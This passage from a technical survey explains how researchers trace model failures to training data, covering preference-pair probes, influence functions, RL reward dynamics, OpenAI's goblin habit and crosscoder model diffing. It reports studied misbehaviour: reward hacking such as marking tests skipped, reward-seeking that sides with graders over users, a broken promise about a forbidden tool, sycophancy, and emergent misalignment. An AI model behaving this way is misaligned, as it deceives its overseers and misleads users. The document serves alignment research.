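The next step was to describe the change as a direction in the hidden states. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept the 150 requests for which only one combination, the DPO checkpoint with a formatting instruction, gave harmful answers. For each of these they ran the two checkpoints' answers through the SFT checkpoint, averaged its hidden states over each answer, and subtracted:

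behaviour vector = a(prompt, DPO answer) − a(prompt, SFT answer).

The probe is the average of the 150 behaviour vectors. Adding it to the SFT checkpoint's hidden states during generation made the checkpoint comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but left its refusals of plain harmful requests nearly unchanged. The probe therefore captures this particular failure and not harmfulness in general.

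Each of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs gets a vector of the same kind:

datapoint vector = a(prompt, preferred answer) − a(prompt, rejected answer).

A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the probe. A high score means that moving from the rejected answer to the preferred one resembles the change DPO made to the model. Both vectors come from the SFT checkpoint, so an investigator needs no gradients and can score the whole dataset in one pass.

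In the top five pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or explicit request, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and the rejected answer refused. In the bottom five, the preferred answer refused and the rejected one complied. One of these preferred answers refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The dataset therefore rewarded the model for mocking a real person but also for refusing to mock a television programme.

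### What retraining added

A ranking only identifies possible causes, so Xiao and Aranguri tested them by changing the dataset and rerunning DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They made the same changes using two other rankings. In one, GPT-5-mini scored how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one. The other used LESS, the gradient-matching method, adapted to DPO.

| Change to the preference data, guided by probes | Fall in the harmful response rate |
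|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 source models | 84% |

Removing pairs is the cleanest of the three tests. The 30,000 pairs are 8% of the data, and together they are an origin of the failure by the counterfactual definition. At this size, the probe did better than the model judge and the gradient method. Both did better than the probe when the researchers removed far fewer pairs, so the probe's advantage does not come from its highest-ranked pairs. Someone who plans to read a few hundred suspicious pairs by hand might do just as well with a model judge.

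The result for swapped labels is harder to interpret, because a swapped pair pushes the model towards refusal. Swapping would therefore make the failure rarer even if the original labels hadn't contributed to it. The same is true of the rebuilt pairs in Zahraei and colleagues' summarising experiment. Xiao and Aranguri take the result as a sign that many pairs were systematically mislabelled. The pairs themselves are better evidence of this, though whether the model should refuse to write a bawdy story about a cartoon ogre, for example, depends on the developer's policy. Swapping also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K, and both filtering and swapping made it slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

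Dropping four source models had the largest effect, but it was probably also the largest change. Twenty language models wrote the answers in the dataset, and the researchers removed every pair that included an answer from any of the four. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would have removed 37% of the pairs, or about 139,000. Dropping four models at random would be a useful comparison. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors and keeps the best match. This evidence is too weak to conclude that those four models caused the failure.

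The failure may originate further upstream, in the grading that produced the preference pairs. GPT-4o graded the answers to each prompt against a rubric. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one. If GPT-4o gave credit for keeping to a word limit, a harmful answer of 48 words could score higher than a refusal, which would explain why the failure occurs only when the prompt includes a formatting instruction. Regrading the 30,000 pairs with a stricter rubric would test this guess. One existing result doesn't support it, because removing the top pairs worked no better when the judge's ranking also took instruction-following into account.

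The study's cost comparison also needs a qualification, because the probe depends on 150 requests that were expensive to find. Scoring the full dataset with the finished probe takes about 12 hours on one H100 GPU, or $30. The gradient method takes 128 hours, or $320, and the judge costs $500. But to find the 150 requests, the researchers generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without formatting instructions, from two checkpoints. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as the judge scored in the preference data. At the same price per answer, that would cost roughly $2,100. The gradient method also needs these requests, but the judge doesn't. The probe is the least expensive option for a team that already has good examples of its failure, since it can skip most of the search.

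All of these tests stop after DPO. OLMo 2 goes through reinforcement learning afterwards, and the repaired checkpoints did not.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find failures without knowing in advance what to look for. They computed behaviour vectors for random user prompts and datapoint vectors for random preference pairs, compared every prompt with every pair, and grouped the results. One group of pairs was linked to longer greetings and another to changes of format. Two more were linked to harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. The preferred answers complied in one of these groups and refused in the other, so the pairs in the second group had worked against the change, but their effect was outweighed. These two groups mixed ordinary harmful requests with ones that had a formatting instruction, and the researchers don't claim that this method alone would have revealed the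 trigger.

Their probe depends on the hidden states of the model under investigation. They contrast it with methods that use a separate embedding model, such as *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), which learns readable descriptions of preference data. Such descriptions can help an investigator who doesn't yet have two checkpoints to compare.

### Tracing a reward model's bias to its comparisons

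In RLHF, preference pairs are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model. Tracing a failure to the pairs therefore requires showing both that they biased the reward model and that this bias changed the language model's behaviour.

Influence functions can estimate the first link. Let b be the bias of interest, such as the average score of answers that agree with a user's mistake minus the average score of answers that correct it. In a dataset of n pairs, the contribution of one pair to b is about

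(1/n) × (1 − P) × ∇bᵀ H⁻¹ [∇r(preferred) − ∇r(rejected)],

where P is the probability that the fitted reward model gives to the recorded preference. A pair that it predicts with 99% confidence has a weight of 0.01, while a pair that contradicts it, with P = 10%, has a weight of 0.9. Rankings by influence are therefore good at finding odd labels. They are much worse at finding a bias that most raters share, because the reward model predicts those pairs well and each has a small weight.

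For example, suppose the two answers in each of 1,000 pairs differ only in whether they agree with the user, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 600 pairs. The best-fitting reward gives agreement an advantage of ln(600/400), or 0.405. The formula gives each of those 600 pairs an influence of +0.0017 and each of the other 400 an influence of −0.0025, so the pairs that oppose the bias have the largest individual influences. The influences of all 1,000 pairs sum to zero, even though the reward clearly favors agreement. Influence describes the effect of a small change to the data, so it cannot divide the whole bias among the pairs.

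It can still suggest a repair. Removing 200 of the 600 pairs would eliminate the bias exactly, but the sum of their influences predicts a reduction of only 0.333, about a fifth too small. An error that large justifies refitting the reward model, which takes much less compute than repeating reinforcement learning.

The second link can turn a slight preference into a strong one. If raters favor agreement 60 to 40, its advantage is 0.405, and with β = 0.1 this multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Ideal training would then take a model that agrees 5% of the time to 75%, which is hard to foresee from reading the pairs. An investigator who finds only a slight imbalance in the preference data should therefore calculate its effect at the β used in training before dismissing it.

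Many reward signals do not come from preference data. If the grader is a program or a language model with written instructions, the equivalent test is to change a line of the program or the instructions and score the same answers again.

### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, one update changes the log-probability of a failing answer x by approximately

η × Σ A_i × ∇log π(rollout i) · ∇log π(x),

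where η is the step size and A_i is the rollout's advantage over its group. Each rollout contributes its advantage multiplied by its similarity to the failure. For supervised examples only the similarity matters, so here the same text can have opposite effects. A rollout that scores 0.6 encourages the habits it contains if the group's average is 0.4, and discourages them if the average is 0.8. Two identical rollouts from different stages of the same run can therefore push in opposite directions.

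Rollouts that don't show the failure can also contribute to it. If a model either refuses or complies, and the refusals score below average, training makes refusal less likely and compliance more likely. Searching only for harmful rollouts with high scores would therefore miss part of the cause.

This calculation works for a single update if the developer kept the checkpoint, the rollouts and their scores. The sum of the contributions over many updates describes how the model reached its final state, but it doesn't predict what would have happened without a given prompt. A model trained without that prompt would have generated different rollouts from then on, so there is no fixed dataset of the kind that influence functions assume.

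Chance matters most when a habit is rare. If a habit appears in 0.1% of rollouts and each prompt gets eight rollouts, only about one group in 125 contains the habit, and the rest can't reward it directly. Two runs with the same data and rewards may differ because one happened to sample the habit early, after which it appeared more often and earned more reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer dynamic and focuses on the tendencies a model has before heavy reinforcement learning begins. Sampling the starting checkpoint many times, at the temperature used in training, shows which habits were available for rewards to amplify.

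Sometimes the training process itself is faulty. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, tested whether their system could identify the fault from the curves that engineers watch during reinforcement learning, such as the reward, the KL divergence, the randomness of the outputs and the length of the answers. They deliberately introduced 16 kinds of fault into training runs on arithmetic-style problems, including rewards stuck near zero and episodes that ended too early.

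It did well on obvious faults, with an average F1 score of 86% across the fault types. F1 combines the share of diagnoses that are right with the share of real faults identified. When the same faults were weaker or intermittent, the score fell to 42%. Automatic repair reduced the problem in 46% of cases. The benchmark has 768 faulty runs but only 11 normal ones, which is too few to estimate reliably how often the system would raise a false alarm. Engineers can use this kind of diagnosis to detect that a reward is being exploited, but not to trace a habit in the finished model to the prompts or scores that caused it.

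### The goblins in ChatGPT

A developer can often examine the reward directly by comparing its scores for rollouts with and without a feature. OpenAI did this when its models began to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a company tracing a harmless but peculiar habit to one of its own reward signals.

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. When OpenAI checked the model's verbal tics, it found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase didn't seem alarming, but mentions of the creatures rose further with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so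 these mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with the personality as without it.

The concentration was a useful clue, but it had several possible explanations. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which may be enough to make any model mention goblins occasionally. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI thought the prompt explained part of the pattern and suspected that training had amplified it, because mentions kept rising from one model to the next.

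The company then used Codex, its programming agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. At least 21 datasets are needed to produce 76.2%, with goblins scoring higher in 16 of them. If goblins were equally likely to score higher or lower in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to occur by chance. The preference for goblins is therefore probably real, but a count of datasets can't show whether it was strong enough to account for the whole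 rise.

A little algebra shows what the missing number would add. Let q be the share of a group's rollouts that mention a goblin, and d the amount by which their average score exceeds that of the others. The advantage of a goblin rollout is then (1 − q)d on average, and that of a rollout without one is −qd. The overall pressure towards goblins is the share times the advantage, or

q(1 − q)d.

The pressure is small while the behaviour is rare and grows as the behaviour becomes more common, as with agreement in Shapira and colleagues' formula. This is consistent with a habit that developed gradually over several models, but it is not evidence that the reward caused the habit.

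The audit also doesn't show whether the reward responded to the word "goblin" or to something that came with it. Answers with goblins may simply have been more playful, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Training would spread the word in either case, because it makes the whole rollout more likely, but the right repair depends on which explanation is correct. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the same answer again would quickly settle the question. If the score stayed the same, banning the word would only let another verbal tic take its place. OpenAI did find other such tics, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

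### How far the goblin evidence goes

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the uses of "goblin" occurred without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the word appeared during training with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

OpenAI infers, plausibly, that the habit transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. Suppose the rates with and without the prompt had been 1% and 0.01%, and both had tripled. The log-odds would have risen by nearly the same amount in each condition, as we would expect if the model had learned one general tendency to mention goblins and the prompt added to it. But a different reward or dataset that encouraged goblins everywhere would produce the same parallel rise. The audit makes this less likely, since one reward stood out so clearly. Rerunning the stage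 without the Nerdy reward would test the inference directly, but OpenAI reports no such run.

The company also describes a loop in which the reward makes goblins more common in rollouts, developers use some of those rollouts as example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model starts out more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. It is an inference, not a measurement, that these examples came from recycled rollouts and that they made GPT-5.5's habit worse. A comparison with older fine-tuning data would have helped, because some conversations, such as those about fantasy novels, would mention goblins anyway.

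OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. The drop confirms that the personality prompt was bringing out the mentions, but it doesn't test the reward's role, because the model's parameters had not changed. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training examples with creature words, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress the mentions.

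GPT-5.5's behavior shows that the personality prompt wasn't the whole problem. We can't separate the remaining possible causes, because OpenAI doesn't state how much of GPT-5.5's training used the old reward. If the reward was still active, it may have taught the habit again; otherwise, the habit must have come through inherited data or some other signal. Training two more models would distinguish these possibilities, one with the reward but without the creature examples, and one with the examples but without the reward.

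OpenAI's goblin investigation got further than the published accounts of GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI identified a particular reward and compared its scores on the same tasks. It helped a great deal that a program can count the word "goblin" in millions of rollouts without a judge, whereas no single word identifies flattery.

### Traits that no single environment explains

The Nerdy reward was one signal with a narrow purpose, but other traits may come from reinforcement learning as a whole, which trains a model in many environments. An environment consists of a task, whatever the model can act on, and a grader that scores the result. Lambert (2026) writes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that current agent training uses around a million environments and that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining. If every environment slightly favours the same habit,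 q(1 − q)d is tiny in each one, so removing any one of them would change almost nothing, even though all the pushes are in the same direction.

Reward-seeking is the trait that worries safety researchers most. A reward-seeking model has some representation of its grader and does what it predicts the grader will reward, even when its user or developer wants something else. Reward hacking, by contrast, means earning a high score without doing the task properly. A model that always marks difficult tests as skipped is hacking its reward, but it may have learned a simple trick that an investigator can trace to a few coding environments. A reward-seeker can find a different trick for each new task, or behave well because it predicts that good behaviour will score highly.

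In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for reward-seeking in checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They changed the model's beliefs about what its grader wants by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Reading the model's reasoning isn't a reliable test, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wants isn't reliable either, because the model may not believe it.

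They made two copies of each checkpoint. In one copy's documents, graders reward a feature f, such as a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f (grader likes f) − rate of f (grader dislikes f).

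A model that uses the feature 70% of the time in one copy and 30% in the other has a gap of 40 percentage points. If neither authority affects the model, the gap is zero, because any preference the model already has for or against the feature appears equally in both copies and cancels out.

On three harmless features of coding style, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap between them stayed small and fairly flat. The grader's influence also grew in a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then can't finish the task without it. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents described graders as rewarding honesty or completed tasks. The early checkpoint's behaviour depended on this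 much less.

The team checked the method on models with known dispositions. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, and this raised the gap on one coding feature from 33 points to 86. In a Kimi K2.5 model that had developed a weaker tendency to hack, the gap changed much less. The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please.

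The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points, so the change between checkpoints is more informative than a positive gap alone. But the gap could also grow because the model acts on the invented documents more often, even if its preference for the grader stays the same. Suppose a checkpoint acts on the documents a share u of the time, and in those cases sides with the grader with probability g. The gap is then u(2g − 1). With g fixed at 80%, a rise in u from 0.3 to 0.9 would raise the gap from 18 points to 54. Testing how well each checkpoint has absorbed the documents would exclude this explanation, but the flat controls don't, because the gap for a pair of authorities that the model treats equally would stay at zero throughout.

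If the increase is real, comparing checkpoints has traced it to reinforcement learning. But Højmark and colleagues followed only one run and did not retrain o3 with different environments, so they cannot tell which features of the training mattered.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a toy model, suggests that variety itself may be the cause. It treats each rollout as either reward-seeking or not. Its equations resemble the replicator dynamics that biologists use for competing strategies, in which a strategy's share p grows in proportion to p(1 − p) times its advantage over the alternative. The model being trained can also get better at either approach, and practice in one environment may help in the others.

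Suppose practice at reward-seeking in one environment passes on a tenth of its benefit to every other environment, while practice at task-specific tricks passes on a hundredth. With 100 environments, skill at reward-seeking then grows 10.9 times as fast as with one (1 + 99 × 0.1), while task-specific skill grows only about twice as fast. Reward-seeking can therefore win out when a model trains on all 100, even if it would lose in each environment alone. In the essay's simulations, a model that was less inclined to seek reward at the start needed more environments before reward-seeking took over, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting rate.

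The result depends on two favourable assumptions, that reward-seeking increases reward on average and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as direct skill does. The simulations also treat the two kinds of skill as separate, so improving direct skill at a task never helps a reward-seeker do it. Allowing such help would make it easier for reward-seeking to prevail. Nobody had measured these quantities in a real model when the essay appeared.

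Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common. The team verified it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Someone using this framework to trace a failure might find that a trait originates in a pressure that thousands of environments share, such as a grader that can see only the final result. The ablation to run would then change that shared property in all of those environments at once.

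*Physics of RL* suggests that such theories probably can't be tested by examining existing training runs, and proposes building small models instead. Researchers would first fine-tune a model so that reasoning about the grader helps it in certain environments, then run reinforcement learning in each environment alone and in increasingly large collections of them. If variety contributes to reward-seeking, the larger collections should produce it from a lower starting rate. Researchers would hold the total number of rollouts constant so that they don't mistake an effect of longer training for an effect of variety.

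## Comparing a model's internals before and after a stage

Almost every method so far starts from a failure that someone has already noticed. Behavioural tests find only what their designers thought to look for. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. Comparing a model's internals before and after a stage can reveal changes that nobody was looking for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that such a comparison might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, though this is speculation. They also note that Anthropic used such comparisons on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how its awareness of being tested emerged during training.

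### Subtracting activations

The numbers in a model's hidden states are its activations. The simplest comparison runs the same text through both checkpoints and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference at the model's middle layer:

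δ_j = average of [h_after(j) − h_before(j)].

The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so any tendency that can be read from δ is one the model now has everywhere. To read δ, the researchers inserted it into the model's activations on a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated tokens, and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. They also added a multiple of δ to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests, a technique known as steering. One Qwen model had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

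To score the method, researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what each of 33 test models had been trained to do. Each model had learned false facts, bad advice, a preference for cats or a word-guessing game. When the agent could also try five prompts on the two versions of each model, it identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. An agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences identified it for 39%.

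These test models are much easier cases than a real training stage. All the examples in each dataset share a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic constantly. When the researchers reset the fine-tuned models' activations along δ to their earlier values, the models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace.

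The agent did about as well in a more realistic setting, where the "before" model was the base model and so the difference also included all of the developer's post-training. Subtraction may therefore reveal a narrow dataset used late in training, but finding nothing is no evidence that a broad stage was harmless.

### Amplifying the difference

A stage can also make a behaviour more common but leave it too rare to appear in a normal test. One remedy is to exaggerate what the stage did. At each step of an answer, both checkpoints give every possible next token a score s, and the investigator samples from

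s_after + α(s_after − s_before).

Suppose a harmful answer always begins with one particular token, and training raised that token's probability from 0.001% to 0.1%. An investigator would need to sample about 1,000 answers to see it once. Training multiplied the token's odds by about 100. Amplifying that change with α = 1 multiplies the odds by 100 again, so the token appears in about 9% of answers. *Narrow Finetuning* mentions that Aranguri and McGrath used this kind of amplification in 2025 to find rare undesired behaviours.

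The 9% is not an estimate of how often users would see the behaviour. Amplification exaggerates accidental differences too, and a large α can make the text incoherent. The investigator still has to find the behaviour in the ordinary model, but now knows what to look for and can sample thousands of answers to the right prompts.

### Finding the features that grew

A difference vector combines everything that changed, and a sparse autoencoder can separate it into parts. The autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and name each one after the texts that activate it most.

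Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method at OpenAI to study why fine-tuning on narrow bad data can make a model malicious in general. After GPT-4o had trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The team looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and measured how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million features had changed.
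2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Steering the misaligned models away from these features made them behave better.
4. They read the texts that activate the ten features most strongly.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. They suggest that the model learns many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, including their other habits.

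A feature that changes a lot between checkpoints may have little to do with the failure. The team ranked features by how much they had risen, and none of the top nine was among the ten that best controlled the failure. Of those ten, the toxic persona feature ranked 10th, and the others ranked from 31st to 573rd.

The toxic persona feature could also give early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above 0% at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

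Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew the failure, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They partly addressed their reliance on knowing the failure by ranking features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But choosing among those 100 by steering still requires a test for the failure.

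Later work has looked for the source of these features earlier in training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model exists, so they cannot merely describe what fine-tuning produced. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeats the feature comparison on four open models. Steering with single features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases. The researchers also scored a million web documents for their influence on these features, and the highest-scoring documents included recurring stories about villains and domination.

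This supports the idea that pretraining introduced the personas and fine-tuning amplified them. It doesn't show that the failure would have been rarer without the villain stories. Showing that would take an ablation like the one by Tice and colleagues, who removed most discussion of AI from the pretraining text.

### One dictionary for both models

A dictionary fitted to one model may describe another poorly, especially after a long stage of training. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both. For each piece of text it computes a single list of feature strengths f_j, most of them zero, and uses it to rebuild both models' activations:

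h_before ≈ Σ f_j b_j and h_after ≈ Σ f_j a_j.

Each feature has one direction for the earlier model (b_j) and one for the later model (a_j). If b_j has shrunk to zero length but a_j has not, the feature appears to be new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these "new" features are not new. The original crosscoder keeps its lists short with a penalty proportional to f_j × (length of b_j + length of a_j). This penalty can go wrong in two ways.

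The crosscoder's penalty can erase a weak feature. Suppose a concept has a strength of 2 in the later model and 0.4 in the earlier one, and the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus a penalty equal to the rebuilt strength. The best rebuilt strength is then the true strength minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder rebuilds the concept at 1.5 in the later model and zero in the earlier one, so the concept looks new although it only became stronger.

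The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, since the penalty is the same either way. The team found pairs of such features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

The test for both errors is to find the multiple of a supposedly new feature that best fits the earlier model's activations, then divide it by the best multiple for the later model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the later model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 "chat-only" features failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, mostly avoided the problem.

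To test whether the features matter, they then added sets of them to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens measured, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. For the original crosscoder, ranking features by direction length did not show which ones mattered.

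However, a much simpler intervention did at least as well as the better half of the features. It used the chat model's activations at the special markers around each turn and the base model's everywhere else. The crosscoder also failed to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations, and over full answers that part affected behaviour about as much as the part it captured.

The main limitation for tracing is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that now responds to different text, so it can't show whether a stage introduced a behaviour or amplified it. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from the same base model and data. They report that supervised fine-tuning rapidly adds many highly specialised features, but these may also be old concepts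 that now respond to different text.

Jiralerspong and Bricken extended crosscoders to models with different architectures, reserving part of the dictionary for each model. This helps someone who has no earlier checkpoint and can only compare a model with another company's. They found a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not known to look for. But most features in the reserved parts did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. A feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen3-8B in all five training runs of the crosscoder, while some narrower features appeared in only two or three. They recommend crosscoders as a first screen, and make no claim about which training produced a feature.

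### From features to training data

Several methods trace a feature back to the training examples that may have shaped it. Kowal and colleagues' Concept Influence method ranks examples by their influence on a feature instead of on a failing answer. They showed that the much faster scores based on hidden states approximate this method but leave out, among other things, the correction for the rest of the data. They also grouped training examples by the features they activate and removed whole groups. Removing groups chosen by Concept Influence changed the model's malice more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) similarly scores training data by its influence on a single component of the model, such as an attention head.

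Many behaviours depend on several features at once. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) predicted how readily Llama 3.2 3B refuses a request from a weighted sum of 75 features. They then took one training step on each of 200 examples and calculated how each step would change the weights in this sum. One example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. It also made features for religious and ethnic groups count more towards refusal.

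With help from human reviewers, Habibi and colleagues removed examples that mainly affected an unrelated feature, then fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy was 84.0%, up from 79.5% with all 200 examples, a gain of nine correct answers on a test of 200. The model scored 85.0% before any fine-tuning, though it refused fewer harmful requests. The researchers used a single random seed and did not compare their method with removing examples at random, so the gain may have come from having fewer refusals in the data. The weighted sum is also a crude model of refusal. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

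The strongest evidence comes from preference data. Goodfire's earlier work on OLMo 2 compared pairs with a behaviour vector for a known failure. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, instead tried to predict what DPO would change before running it. They used Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, which has some 260,000 preference pairs, according to Goodfire. For each pair they recorded which features were more active in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. They grouped related features, grouped pairs about similar topics, and computed

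Δ = average preference for a feature group within a topic − average preference for it elsewhere.

The subtraction removes general effects, such as preferred answers being longer and so activating more features.

They then ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how the features in its answers changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in those changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which groups pairs by features of the prompt, explained 58%, partly because many of its groups contained only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci, and they used the same dictionary to predict and measure the changes, so these figures don't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on other prompts, or behaviour that the dictionary doesn't represent.

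The analysis found preference pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests, and tests confirmed that DPO made the model refuse such requests less often. The analysis also predicted flattery in answers about speculative physics and invented links in answers on sensitive subjects, and both increased after DPO.

Knowing the feature did not make these faults easy to remove. The researchers tried to prevent four of the narrower ones during training, and only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering questionable fan fiction out of the preference data, for example, did not stop DPO from making the model write more of it. The researchers then found a much larger group of such examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. The model was also highly sycophantic before DPO. In both cases, the preference pairs had probably amplified behavior from an earlier stage.

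Features that occur together are hard to separate. When Bhalla and colleagues discouraged one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model usually produced fewer tables and emojis as well. Intervening on one feature can therefore remove a failure that depends on a related one.

### What a changed feature justifies

If a feature grew during a stage, the investigator has a reason to write a new behaviour test. For example, if the texts that activate the feature most strongly are sarcastic bad advice, the test should ask for advice. The checkpoints from before and after the stage should each answer it many times without steering. If the failure rate hasn't changed, the feature may be an early warning or may mean nothing.

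If the rate has changed, steering can show whether the feature is able to produce the failure. But a strong enough push can produce behaviour that the model would never reach by itself. A closer test is to undo only the change that training made, as the *Narrow Finetuning* team did with δ. For a feature direction v of length 1, the investigator runs both checkpoints on the same text and replaces the later model's activation with

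h_after + [v · (h_before − h_after)] v.

If the failure then becomes much rarer, the change along v probably accounts for much of it. Making the same replacement along other directions serves as a control, because any disturbance might make the failure rarer. *Narrow Finetuning* takes its control directions from differences between the model's activations, since a random direction usually has almost no effect and would make any feature look important by comparison.

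Even then, the result concerns how the finished model produces the failure, not which data caused it. The investigator can search the stage's data for examples that activate the feature, or for preference pairs whose two responses activate it differently, and retrain without them. If the feature was already active before the stage, the search should include data from earlier stages too.

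## Preparing a training run so that its effects can be traced later

The methods described so far depend on whatever the developer happened to keep. Two others require work during training. In the first, the developer logs every update so that investigators can later estimate what the model would have been like without a given stage. In the second, the model learns to name the dataset that an answer resembles. Both methods are still experimental. Most inquiries depend more on ordinary records, many of which take up little space.

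### Estimating a stage's effect from a log

In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, which appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Zhang and colleagues estimate a stage's counterfactual effect without rerunning training. Let γ be a test score, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and θ_K the model's parameters after the last training step, K. The effect of a stage is

τ = γ(θ_K) − γ(θ′_K),

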